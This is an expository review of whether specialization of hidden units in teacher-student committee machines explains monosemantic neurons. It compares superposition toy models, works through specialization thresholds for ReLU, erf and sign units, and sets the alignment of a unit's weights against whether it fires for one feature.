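# Whether specialization in committee machines is a valid model of monosemantic neurons

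## The two models and the comparison between them

A committee machine is a small neural network with one hidden layer of neurons, whose outputs it adds up or counts as votes. Statistical physicists took it up in the early 1990s because it is simple enough for them to calculate how it learns. A monosemantic neuron is a neuron in a trained network, usually a much bigger one, that responds to a single recognizable property of the input, such as the color red or a dog's snout. The two are studied in separate literatures, but something similar seems to happen in both. When a committee machine learns to imitate another network, each of its neurons can come to match one neuron of that network. Physicists call this specialization, and they have a detailed theory of when it happens. If that theory explains why a neuron in a committee machine comes to match one target neuron, it might also explain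 why a neuron in an image classifier or a language model responds to one concept.

The question matters to people who try to explain networks from their parts, because a neuron that responds to one thing is easy to explain. Language models seem to have few such neurons. According to the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 (under 2%) of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model.

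### Teacher, student and committee

A neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function g to the sum. The weights together form the neuron's weight vector, and the output of g is its activation. Two common choices for g are ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and erf, a smooth S-shaped curve.

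In a teacher-student experiment, a physicist fixes one network, the teacher, and uses its outputs to label random inputs. A second network, the student, trains on these examples. The method is useful because the physicist knows exactly what there was to learn and can compare the student's weights with the teacher's to see what the student learned.

Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace the committee machine to a 1992 analysis of a network that summed several single-neuron classifiers, each receiving a separate part of the input. Other physicists soon extended the analysis to units that all receive the whole input. The name best fits the version for yes-or-no classification, where the output is the majority vote of the hidden units. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019) describes the "soft" committee machine, in which the hidden units have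 continuous activations and the output is their sum. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer, while those from the hidden layer to the output stay fixed.

The standard setup comes from Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. For an input x made of N numbers, a student with K hidden units and a teacher with M hidden units compute

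student(x) = g(J₁·x) + g(J₂·x) + … + g(J_K·x)

teacher(x) = g(B₁·x) + g(B₂·x) + … + g(B_M·x)

Here J_i is the weight vector of student unit i, B_j is the weight vector of teacher unit j, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Training lowers the average of ½[student(x) − teacher(x)]². Saad and Solla use teacher vectors that have length one and are perpendicular (orthogonal) to one another.

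Saad and Solla track the overlaps R_ij = J_i·B_j, which "measure the similarity between the weights" of a student node and a teacher node (*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, 2019). When an overlap is divided by the lengths of the two vectors, a value of 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Saad and Solla use inputs whose components are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. For such inputs, R_ij is also the correlation between the sum that reaches student unit i and the sum that reaches teacher unit j. When N is large, these sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so the average error depends only on the student-teacher, student-student and teacher-teacher overlaps.

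Physicists usually compress the table of overlaps further, into one or two numbers called order parameters, which indicate what state a large network is in. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) uses Δ = R − S, where R is the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit and S is its overlap with any other. Δ is zero when every student unit resembles all teacher units equally, and close to one when the student has specialized, which in this model takes enough training data. Several student units can also align with the same teacher unit, as they do early in training in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), before they separate.

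### Many features in few dimensions

The other model starts from the problem that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, though Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word for the structure inside the network that carries the property. One proposed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The suspected excess is large in big models, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a layer of dimension n that represents "many more than n" features.

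Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network in which superposition demonstrably occurs. Its input is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value lies somewhere between 0 and 1; otherwise its value is exactly zero. The smaller p is, the sparser the features. (Elhage and colleagues write S for the probability of a zero, so their S is 1 − p.) A matrix W squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, reads them back:

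h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the offsets b to keep x′ close to x. The loss is the sum over features of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where the importance I_i weights the squared error on feature i. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. If that column has length zero, the network does not store the feature.

If the network stores two features in directions that are not perpendicular and only one is active, the readout for the other picks up a false signal, called interference. This signal equals the dot product of the two columns times the active feature's value. The ReLU removes it if it is negative, and a negative offset b lets the ReLU remove small positive signals too. Interference therefore causes errors mainly when both features are active together. For independent features with p = 0.01, that happens on one input in ten thousand, so the network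 loses little by storing them in overlapping directions. Dense features are active nearly all the time, so the loss occurs on nearly every input.

The experimental results agree with this reasoning. With five dense features and two dimensions, the trained network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all perpendicular. In a run with 20 features and about five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs with exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than m features, however sparse they were.

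Superposition is a property of a layer that stores more features than it has neurons. Some neurons in such a layer must represent several features, which makes those neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in a layer with enough neurons for every feature, so finding them does not prove superposition.

### What corresponds to what

The two models are similar in structure as well as vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues describe the input to their toy model as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. They hypothesize that a real network approximately simulates this larger one with fewer neurons. If we treat the larger network as the teacher and the smaller one as the student, this becomes a teacher-student problem in which the student has fewer units than the teacher. The number of teacher units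 M then corresponds to n, and the number of student units K to m.

| Committee machine | Superposition research |
|---|---|
| Teacher unit, with weight vector B_j | Feature |
| Student unit, with weight vector J_i | Neuron |
| Matrix of overlaps R_ij | Map from features to neurons (the matrix W in the toy model) |
| Specialized phase: each student unit overlaps strongly with one teacher unit | Monosemantic layer: each neuron responds to one feature |

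The unspecialized phase and a polysemantic layer are a much weaker match than the pairs in the table. For three student units and three teacher units, Saad and Solla calculate that before specialization, at a small learning rate, every overlap R_ij is the same, about 0.26. All three student vectors point in one direction, midway between the three teacher vectors, so the three units compute the same quantity and most of the layer's capacity is unused. A single neuron viewed alone would show a mixture both here and in a layer in superposition, but the superposed layer holds more features than it has dimensions, in directions that differ from one another.

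### Where the setups differ

| | Committee machine, as usually studied | Superposition toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Width ratio (neurons to features) | One, though some work treats narrow and wide students | Below one: for example, 20 dimensions for 80 features |
| Number of features | Few compared with the number of inputs | As many as the inputs, and more than the hidden dimensions |
| Sparsity | Dense: every input drives every teacher unit | Adjustable, from dense to very sparse |
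| Orthogonality | Perpendicular teacher vectors | Perpendicular at the input; the stored directions cannot all be |
| Outputs | One number, the sum over the units | One output for each feature |
| What drives the change | Amount of training data | Sparsity and importance of the features |
| Are neurons a privileged basis? | Yes | No, in the basic version |

Some of these rows describe conventions that theorists have already relaxed. Saad and Solla considered a student with fewer units than its teacher, and *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* treats teachers whose width grows with the size of the input. Still, the usual limit lets the number of inputs go to infinity while keeping the number of hidden units small, a regime that Gabrié and colleagues call atypical. The teacher's features also need not be active on every example, since a ReLU unit outputs zero on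 about half of all Gaussian inputs. But such a unit is still active far more often than the rare features that can share neurons with little interference.

The difference in the outputs row probably matters. The toy model has a separate output for each feature, so confusing two features increases its error directly. A committee machine produces one sum, and its error depends only on that sum. If g passed each unit's input on unchanged, the student's output would be (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_K)·x, which depends on the total of the weight vectors and not on how the units divide it. Matching individual student units to teacher units would then bring no further reduction in error. Specialization therefore requires nonlinear hidden units, as Gabrié and colleagues note. The toy model also needs a nonlinearity, but there it filters out interference, which allows features to be packed together in superposition.

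The last row concerns the word "neuron". A layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, typically the function g applied to each unit separately, makes the individual units special directions. The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no such function, so rotating h and adjusting W to match gives the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis. By that usage, the basic model has features in superposition but no neurons that could be monosemantic. A fair comparison with a committee machine needs a variant with a nonlinear hidden layer.

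Even a perfect match between the committee machine and the toy model would not show that the committee machine is a valid model of real networks. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

### How the comparison appears in print

Several papers mention the two subjects together, mostly in passing. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) comes closest to treating them as one. Its introduction describes a spectrum from shared to specialized representations in brains and artificial networks, and cites Golden Gate Claude as an extreme of that spectrum. In that 2024 demonstration, Anthropic strengthened one feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, inside its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper then studies specialization in teacher-student networks, focusing mainly on the influence of the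 starting weights.

Specialization is less closely linked to monosemanticity than the introduction by Jarvis and colleagues suggests. The Golden Gate feature is a direction across many neurons, which makes it a poor example of a representation localized in one unit. Later, they also distinguish their definition of specialization, which comes from statistical physics, from the one used in other research. In their definition, one neuron accounts for all the variance associated with a feature while the others stay inactive. In the other research, specialization means that a part of a network is "only being activated by one interpretable feature", which is close to monosemanticity but is not what they study.

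In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) train students with fewer neurons than the teacher and ask whether each student neuron should copy one teacher neuron or average several. They call this regime "relevant for the superposition of features" in their discussion of related work. In terms of the table, they change the width ratio and keep nearly everything else, including Gaussian inputs and perpendicular teacher vectors. Superposition in the toy model depends on sparsity, so their results are only partly relevant to it.

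*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defending the comparison. It studies networks trained on data that fall into clusters, and cites the alignment of student neurons with teacher neurons as an earlier observation of neuron specialization, noting that this alignment depends on the starting weights. It measures specialization and monosemanticity separately. A neuron is specialized if its weights line up with the directions that belong to one cluster, and monosemantic if its activation comes mostly from inputs in that cluster. The two often occur together in the paper's experiments, but it states that specialization does not guarantee monosemanticity.

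*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a single neuron using the vocabularies of both committee machines and superposition. The paper compares the neurons of a teacher network that processes text with those of a student, and one teacher neuron, number 4300, has no real counterpart in the student. The best weight alignment of any student neuron with it is 0.256. Instead, a group of student neurons performs its function, including one for em-dashes, one for commas and line breaks, and one for digits. The case study treats this as superposition. It uses the terms "teacher" and "student" but not the theory of committee machines.

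Nobody appears to have argued that specialization in a committee machine and monosemanticity in a trained network are the same phenomenon with the same explanation. The published claims are weaker: that the two lie on one spectrum, that one regime is relevant to the other, or that one is an earlier observation of something similar.

### What "valid model" can mean

Whether the comparison holds depends on how much one asks of a model. Three standards are worth keeping apart.

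The same cause has to produce the effect in both systems. In the committee machine, more data favors units that differ from one another. In the toy model, storing another feature benefits the network but causes interference, and sparsity shifts the balance between the two. These could be the same trade-off or different ones. One could test this by making a committee machine's inputs sparse while holding the amount of data fixed, or by varying the amount of data in a superposition model while holding sparsity fixed, and checking whether the units respond as the shared explanation predicts.

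The two systems show the **same qualitative behavior** if they pass through similar states in a similar order, for instance from mixed units to dedicated ones as some quantity increases. A model can meet this standard even if its behavior has a different cause. Papers on both systems describe phase diagrams and phase changes, but so do papers on water and magnets, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a shared cause.

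For the two models to share numerical thresholds, the point at which committee machines specialize would have to predict, after suitable conversion, the point at which neurons become monosemantic. This is a demanding requirement, because thresholds differ even among committee machines. Afanah and Rosenow find that ReLU units specialize gradually once the data pass a critical amount, which depends on the noise in training. With S-shaped units, the change is sudden. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) finds a threshold when there are few hidden units compared with inputs, but none when the number of hidden units is a sizable fraction of the number of inputs. A network can therefore match none of these thresholds and still specialize for the same reason as a committee machine.

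## How hidden units specialize as training data grows

A fairly short calculation gives these thresholds and also explains why the units of a committee machine specialize. In the simplest version, the student and teacher each have K units, so the student could copy the teacher exactly. It does so only once the number of training examples exceeds a certain multiple of the number of weights. That multiple depends on the function g and on how noisy the training is.

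### From a million weights to three numbers

Most papers on this problem add two conventions to the soft committee machine. The student's weight vectors have length one, like the teacher's, and both networks divide their sums by √K so that outputs stay about the same size as K grows.

The generalization error ε is half the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's on new inputs. Multiplying out the square gives a list of terms, each of which is the average product of two units' activations. For Gaussian sums, that average depends only on the correlation c between the sums that reach the two units. If both are ReLU units, it equals

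c/4 + [√(1 − c²) + c·arcsin c] / (2π)

Here c is the overlap between the two units. A student with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has a million weights, but we can calculate its error from 10,000 overlaps with teacher units and 4,950 overlaps between pairs of student units.

Theorists usually also assume that all student units have the same pattern of overlaps. They number the units so that student unit i is paired with teacher unit i. Three numbers then describe the whole network: the overlap R between a student unit and its own teacher unit, the overlap S between a student unit and each of the other teacher units, and the overlap C between two student units. The difference between R and S is Δ.

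### What the student has learned before it specializes

With little data, R equals S. In a large network, both are 1/K and C is close to zero, according to *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*. Each student unit has then learned equally from all the teacher's units.

That share is a small part of the unit's weights. If K is 100, a student unit has an overlap of 0.01 with each teacher unit and 0.1 with the direction of their average, so that direction accounts for only 1% of the squared length of the unit's weight vector. The other 99% lies in directions unrelated to the teacher. An unspecialized unit is thus a poor model of a polysemantic neuron, since it hardly responds to any of the features it supposedly mixes.

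Before the units specialize, the K student vectors add up to the same total as the teacher vectors, because their unrelated parts cancel. The ReLU of a number u is u/2 + |u|/2. Summed over all units, the u/2 parts depend only on the total weight vector, so the student reproduces their sum correctly. It gets the |u|/2 parts wrong because they depend on the individual vectors. This leaves an error of 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, compared with 0.341 for a student with random weights. In a large network, the error stays at this plateau until the units specialize.

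Physicists describe specialization as the breaking of permutation symmetry. Swapping two student units never changes the student's output, because the output is a sum. Before specialization, the swap also leaves the table of overlaps unchanged, since every entry is the same, but once each student unit matches a particular teacher unit, the swap changes the table. There are K! equally good ways to pair the units, and the starting weights and the randomness of training determine which one the student reaches.

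### The contest between error and entropy

A student with very little data does not specialize, even though specializing would lower its error, because specialized settings of the weights are very rare. Almost all choices of K vectors of length one in a space with thousands of dimensions have only a small overlap with the teacher's vectors.

Physicists weigh the two against each other by treating training as a noisy process that visits each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to exp(−β × total training error), where β is the inverse training temperature. When β is small, the noise is strong and the student often has weights that fit the examples badly, but as β grows it comes to stay close to the best fit nearly always. A type of solution can dominate because it fits well or because it occupies a large volume of weight space. The logarithm of that volume is its entropy.

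The calculation is easiest when the noise is very strong and a correspondingly large number of examples P makes up for it. Then only the combination α = βP/(NK) matters. For large K, the formulas in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* reduce to a single function of Δ, which the student in effect minimizes:

F(Δ) = α·ε(Δ) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²)

ε(Δ) = 1/4 − [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ·arcsin Δ] / (2π)

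The logarithm is the entropy penalty, which grows without limit as Δ approaches one, because a perfect copy of the teacher occupies almost no volume. For small Δ, the penalty is about Δ²/2 and the gain from lower error is about αΔ²/(4π). The two are equal at α = 2π, or about 6.28. With less data than that, the penalty for even slight specialization exceeds the gain, so Δ stays at zero. With more data, Δ rises until the penalty, which grows faster at larger Δ, offsets any further gain. The transition is therefore continuous, with Δ increasing from zero without a jump.

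The student has a hidden unit for every teacher unit from the start. Its units fail to specialize because there is too little data, or training is too noisy, to single out the rare weights that match the teacher's. Superposition has a different cause, a shortage of dimensions.

### ReLU units with any amount of noise

Very noisy training on a vast dataset is convenient to analyze but unrealistic. Afanah and Rosenow treat any level of noise. To average over the examples that a student might receive, they use the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. This method considers several copies of the student trained on the same examples and calculates how much the copies resemble one another and the teacher.

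In their paper, α is P/(NK), the plain number of examples per weight, and β appears separately. Specialization begins at

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

When the noise is strong, the 2π/β term dominates and the formula agrees with the simpler calculation. As the noise disappears, the threshold falls to about 0.57, so a student that trains without noise can begin to specialize with fewer examples than it has weights. Before the threshold, the error plateau is 1/4 − 1/(2π) at every noise level. Just past the threshold, Δ grows as the square root of α − α_c, and the error falls in proportion to α − α_c. With abundant data, Δ approaches one, the error shrinks as 1/(2αβ), and the copies in the replica calculation match unit by unit, apart from how the units are numbered.

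For β = 5, the formula gives α_c = 1.26 + 0.57 = 1.83. Afanah and Rosenow checked their approximations near the threshold at this β against a numerical solution of the full equations. A student with N = 10,000 inputs and K = 100 hidden units has a million weights, so it begins to specialize at about 1.83 million examples. With β = 1, it would need about 6.85 million, and without noise about 570,000.

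Just past the threshold, the units are only weakly specialized. At β = 5, Afanah and Rosenow's formula for Δ near the transition gives about 0.09 when the student has 1% more data than the threshold and about 0.18 when it has 4% more. The error has fallen by less than 1% of its plateau value at the first point and by about 3% at the second, so someone who watched only the error could easily miss when the units begin to differ.

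The theory assumes that the number of hidden units, K, is large, and a hundred is probably enough. For strong noise, *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* gives the leading correction for finite K. At K = 100, this correction raises the error at the threshold by about 0.0016, compared with a plateau error of 0.091, and makes the plateau slope slightly downward. The threshold hardly changes with K. In the same strong-noise limit, *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* puts it at 6.1 for two units and 6.2 for ten, compared with 6.28 for infinitely many.

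ReLU students can also specialize with negative R. A student unit then points away from its teacher unit and is active exactly when the teacher unit is inactive. This works because ReLU(u) = ReLU(−u) + u. The reversed unit supplies ReLU(−u), and the other student units together supply u through small overlaps. In the limit of large K, *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* finds exactly the same error for reversed students as for properly aligned ones. Its simulations with 50 inputs, four hidden units and 24 examples per weight produced both kinds, depending on a slight bias in the starting weights. A student unit can therefore be strongly tied to one teacher unit and still respond to the opposite half of the inputs.

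All of this describes an idealized noisy process, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Barbier, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, tested how much this difference matters. They used networks with many hidden units but far more inputs, and allowed almost any activation function. In their theory, too, specialization begins when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. They then trained students with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, starting either from random weights or from weights near the teacher's. At each amount of data, at least one of the two starting points led to the predicted error. They were surprised that plain gradient descent also came close, given enough data.

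For units that square their input, Barbier and colleagues' equations also allow a "memorization" solution that is neither specialized nor unspecialized. In this solution, students trained on the same data agree with one another unit by unit, but none of their units lines up with a particular teacher unit. Units can evidently take on distinct, reproducible roles without matching the teacher's features.

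### Why S-shaped units specialize abruptly

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr carried out the strong-noise calculation for erf units in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998). They found a continuous transition at α = 23.7 for K = 2 and an abrupt one for every K ≥ 3. For K = 5, a specialized solution appears at α = 44.3 and becomes dominant at α = 46.6. For very large K, the corresponding values are 61.0 and 69.1.

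The error explains the difference. For large K, the formula of Biehl and colleagues becomes

ε(Δ) = 1/3 − (1 − Δ)/π − (2/π)·arcsin(Δ/2)

A small Δ lowers the entropy by about Δ²/2, the same as for ReLU units. But in the error, the terms proportional to Δ cancel and there is no Δ² term, so the error falls by only about Δ³/(24π). For small Δ, the cube is much smaller than the square, so the drop in error from a slight specialization never makes up for the lost entropy, however large α is. A large specialization can make up for it. At α = 69.1, a state far from the unspecialized one becomes favorable, and Δ jumps from zero to about 0.75.

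This does not happen in networks with two units, because exchanging R and S only renumbers the student units. The error therefore cannot depend on the sign of Δ, so it has no Δ³ term, and specialization sets in continuously.

After an abrupt transition, the unspecialized state is no longer the best one, but it remains a local optimum where training can get stuck. For large K, Biehl and colleagues calculate that this lasts until α = 4πK. With 100 hidden units that is about 1,257, or 18 times the amount of data at which the specialized state becomes dominant. Even then the student may not find the teacher's features. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* reports that the unspecialized state turns into another local optimum, with R smaller than S and a high error, which persists however much data the student gets.

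Whether the transition is continuous seems to depend mainly on how g curves. The Δ² term in the ReLU error comes from the second derivative of g, averaged over Gaussian inputs. This average is positive for ReLU, which bends upward at zero. It is zero for erf, because the upward bend on one side of zero cancels the downward bend on the other. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) finds the same criterion for a related problem, in which a network memorizes random labels and has no teacher. In that problem, ReLU and quadratic units have continuous transitions, while erf and all other odd functions have abrupt ones. The criterion is not perfect, because adding 0.05x² to erf makes the average nonzero but the transition remains abrupt.

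In *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*, Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023) found only continuous transitions for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. ReLU's sharp corner therefore does not explain why its transition is continuous. This gives some support to the comparison with modern networks, many of which use ReLU or GELU, because their neurons could begin to specialize gradually without first having to escape a trap.

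### Yes-or-no labels and the best possible student

In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) studied a Bayes-optimal student in the original voting version, where each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its sum, +1 or −1. Gabrié and colleagues describe such a student as one that knows the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from and how the teacher produces labels, and makes the best possible use of the data. Its threshold is the point at which the examples contain enough information for specialization, whether or not a practical algorithm can extract it.

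With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the transition to specialization is continuous and happens at 2.04 examples per input. With many hidden units, it is abrupt. A specialized solution appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes optimal at 7.65, where the error drops suddenly from a plateau of about 0.28. Sign units therefore show the same pattern as erf units, and both functions are odd.

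The student can get stuck here too. Aubin and colleagues tested approximate message passing, which many researchers believe is the best efficient algorithm for this kind of problem. For large K, it stayed on the plateau even when there was enough data, and they conclude that it needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as NK². The number of examples needed to escape the trap for erf units grows in the same way.

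The thresholds are easy to compare wrongly because the papers count data differently.

| Source | Units | What the threshold counts | Threshold | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afanah and Rosenow | ReLU, large K | P/(NK), for a given β | 2π/β + 0.57 | Continuous |
| *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* | ReLU | βP/(NK), strong noise | 6.1 (K = 2), 6.28 (large K) | Continuous |
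| Biehl and colleagues | erf | βP/(NK), strong noise | 23.7 (K = 2) | Continuous |
| Biehl and colleagues | erf | βP/(NK), strong noise | 46.6 (K = 5), 69.1 (large K) | Abrupt |
| Aubin and colleagues | Sign, K = 2 | P/N | 2.04 | Continuous |
| Aubin and colleagues | Sign, large K | P/(NK) | 7.65 | Abrupt |

The 2.04 for two sign units is the number of examples per input, and each input has two weights, so it amounts to 1.02 examples per weight. The strong-noise values include a factor of β and must be divided by it to give numbers of examples. The values 6.28 for ReLU and 69.1 for erf use the same definition of α, but they do not show that ReLU units need eleven times less data. Doubling the output of every unit in both networks would make the squared error four times as large and the threshold four times as small, although the problem would be the same. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered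 Neural Networks* calls a quantitative comparison between the two "not sensible". Only the type of transition, continuous or abrupt, can still be compared.

### The plateau in online learning

The thresholds describe where training ends up with a fixed set of examples. In online learning, the student uses each example once to adjust its weights slightly, so more training always means more data. Biehl and Schwarze, and separately Saad and Solla, analyzed soft committee machines in 1995, and Saad and Solla tracked the overlaps during online training. The error first drops quickly, then plateaus for a long time, and finally drops again as the units specialize. Biehl and colleagues regard the transitions in their own calculation as the counterparts of these plateaus and trace both to the same permutation symmetry.

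The plateau lasts because similar units receive similar corrections. If two student units have the same weights, every example changes them in the same way, so they can never separate. In practice, their starting weights differ slightly. Training pushes a unit that is slightly closer to one teacher unit further toward it, which enlarges the difference, but this takes a long time when the difference is tiny.

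Units on an online plateau differ from the unspecialized units in the equilibrium theory, even though R equals S for both. Saad and Solla let the lengths of the weight vectors change during training. On their plateau, the identical student vectors lie entirely along the average of the teacher vectors and have shrunk to a length of 1/√(2K − 1), or about 0.45 for three units. The equilibrium calculations fix the length at one, and in a large network most of that length is in directions unrelated to the teacher. We therefore cannot infer what an individual neuron responds to from Δ being zero.

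A student on an online plateau can specialize if it continues training on new examples, but a student with a fixed dataset below the equilibrium threshold typically stays unspecialized however long it trains. A trained network whose neurons look mixed could be in either situation, and finding out which would require varying the training time and the amount of data separately.

The online theory first covered units with S-shaped activation functions. *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2024) extends it to other activation functions by writing each one as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which simplify averages over Gaussian inputs.

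### Where each assumption enters

Each step from the weights to the ReLU threshold relies on particular assumptions, and changing one affects the calculation at that step.

| Step | Assumption | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights with overlaps | Many inputs, with uncorrelated components; weights spread over many of them | The sums that reach the units are jointly Gaussian |
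| Write down the error | Perpendicular teacher vectors; as many student units as teacher units; fixed output weights | A perfect copy exists, and its error is zero |
| Reduce the overlaps to R, S and C | All student units are in the same situation | Three numbers describe the student |
| Count the weight settings | Student vectors of length one; far more inputs than hidden units | A simple formula gives the entropy |
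| Balance error against entropy | Training reaches equilibrium; examples grow in proportion to NK | The most probable state minimizes one function |
| Average over datasets | Strong noise, or interchangeable copies in the replica method | The result does not depend on the particular examples |
| Obtain the threshold formula | Large K | Terms of order 1/K drop out |

The Gaussian step fails for some sparse inputs, because a sum with only a few active terms need not be Gaussian. The threshold in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* also disappears unless inputs far outnumber hidden units, although *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) still predicts a threshold for a Bayes-optimal student.

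Treating all student units alike rules out states in which some units have specialized and others have not. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* predicts such partly specialized states in large networks. Afanah and Rosenow leave open whether units specialize one after another and whether their assumption about the copies holds. A real layer with some monosemantic neurons and many mixed ones would look more like a partly specialized state than like either phase in their theory.

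## Whether matching one feature means firing for one feature

The thresholds in the last section mark when a student unit's weights align with a teacher unit's, but monosemanticity concerns the inputs on which a neuron is active. If a ReLU unit's weight vector exactly equals one teacher vector B, its activation depends on only that feature. Yet the unit is still active on half of all Gaussian inputs, like any ReLU unit in these models.

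Whether this unit is monosemantic depends on what counts as the feature. If the feature is the number B·x, the unit represents it exactly whenever it is positive. But interpretability researchers usually mean something that is present in some inputs and absent from others, like a dog's snout. Suppose the feature is present when B·x exceeds 2, which happens on 2.3% of inputs. The unit responds to all of these inputs, but 95% of the inputs that activate it lack the feature, and those inputs supply 74% of its activation energy (its squared activation, averaged over inputs). *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a related ambiguity: a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species.

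Neurons in practical networks usually have an adjustable offset, or bias, like the b in the toy model. With a bias of −2, the unit above would be active only on the 2.3% of inputs that have the feature, and its overlap with the teacher unit would still be 1. The standard committee machine has no biases, so the theory leaves out one of the main things that make a neuron selective.

Biases do seem to matter in trained networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers. Some networks had many more monosemantic neurons than others but reached the same loss. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic neurons had slightly positive ones.

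The sign of the overlap matters too, as with the reversed ReLU units in the last section. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* uses one order parameter to measure signed alignment and another to measure alignment in magnitude. A reversed unit matches its teacher unit perfectly by the second measure.

### An overlap of 0.9

Trained units rarely match a teacher unit exactly. If a student vector J of length one has an overlap of 0.9 with B, then

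J·x = 0.9 (B·x) + √0.19 (r·x)

where r is a vector of length one perpendicular to B. If the inputs are independent and have variance one, the two terms are uncorrelated, with variances 0.81 and 0.19. The matched feature therefore accounts for 81% of the variance of the unit's pre-activation, the sum that enters g. An overlap of 0.7, which still sounds high, would leave it with 49%. Even at 0.9, the ReLU unit and a perfect copy of the teacher unit disagree about whether to be active on 14% of inputs.

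The effect of the other 19% depends on where it comes from. If it is spread over thousands of inputs, it acts as noise. If it all comes from one other feature, the unit's overlap with that feature is √0.19, or about 0.44. Suppose the features are sparse, almost never occur together, and have the value 1 when active. The unit's activation is then 0.9 for the first feature and 0.44 for the second. If the second feature occurs ten times as often, it supplies about 70% of the unit's activation energy. A bias of −0.5 would silence the second feature and leave an activation of 0.4 for the first. The same weight vector can thus belong to a monosemantic neuron or to one that is active mostly for the second feature, depending on its bias.

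The 81% figure also relies on the inputs being independent and equally variable. If the inputs are correlated, a neuron can respond to exactly one feature even though its weights overlap only modestly with that feature's direction. Suppose the first input is a signal plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 cancel the disturbance and recover the signal perfectly, but half of the weight vector's squared length comes from the second input, which contains no signal, so the vector's overlap with the signal's direction is only 0.71. According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights in a linear model of this kind, so the weights alone do not show which part of the input produces the output.

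### Two scores for the same neuron

The clustered data that Abedsoltan and colleagues used to compare weight alignment with selective firing have a separate rule for the label in each cluster. In the first version of the task, there are 25 equally common clusters and 60 input numbers:

- The first 25 numbers reveal the cluster. In cluster c, number c is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.125.
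- The next 25 are standard Gaussian numbers in every cluster. In cluster c, the label depends only on the c-th of them, through a quadratic, cubic, sine or hyperbolic tangent function.
- The last ten are irrelevant.

The network isn't given the cluster's identity, so to predict the label it has to infer which cluster the input came from and use the right number.

The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and were trained on 500,000 examples. Some used ReLU or GELU neurons, and others used gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, each with its own weight vector, applies a function to one of them, and multiplies the results. The function is ReLU in ReGLU neurons and a smooth function similar to ReLU in SwiGLU neurons. The analysis covers only the "active" neurons, the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. For ReLU and GELU neurons, importance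 is the size of the output weight times the length of the weight vector.

The specialization score S_j (unrelated to the overlap S) measures how much of neuron j's weight vector w_j lies in the plane spanned by a cluster's mean μ_c and its predictive direction v_c, the direction that determines the label:

S_j = largest value over c of √[(w_j·μ_c)² + (w_j·v_c)²] / |w_j|

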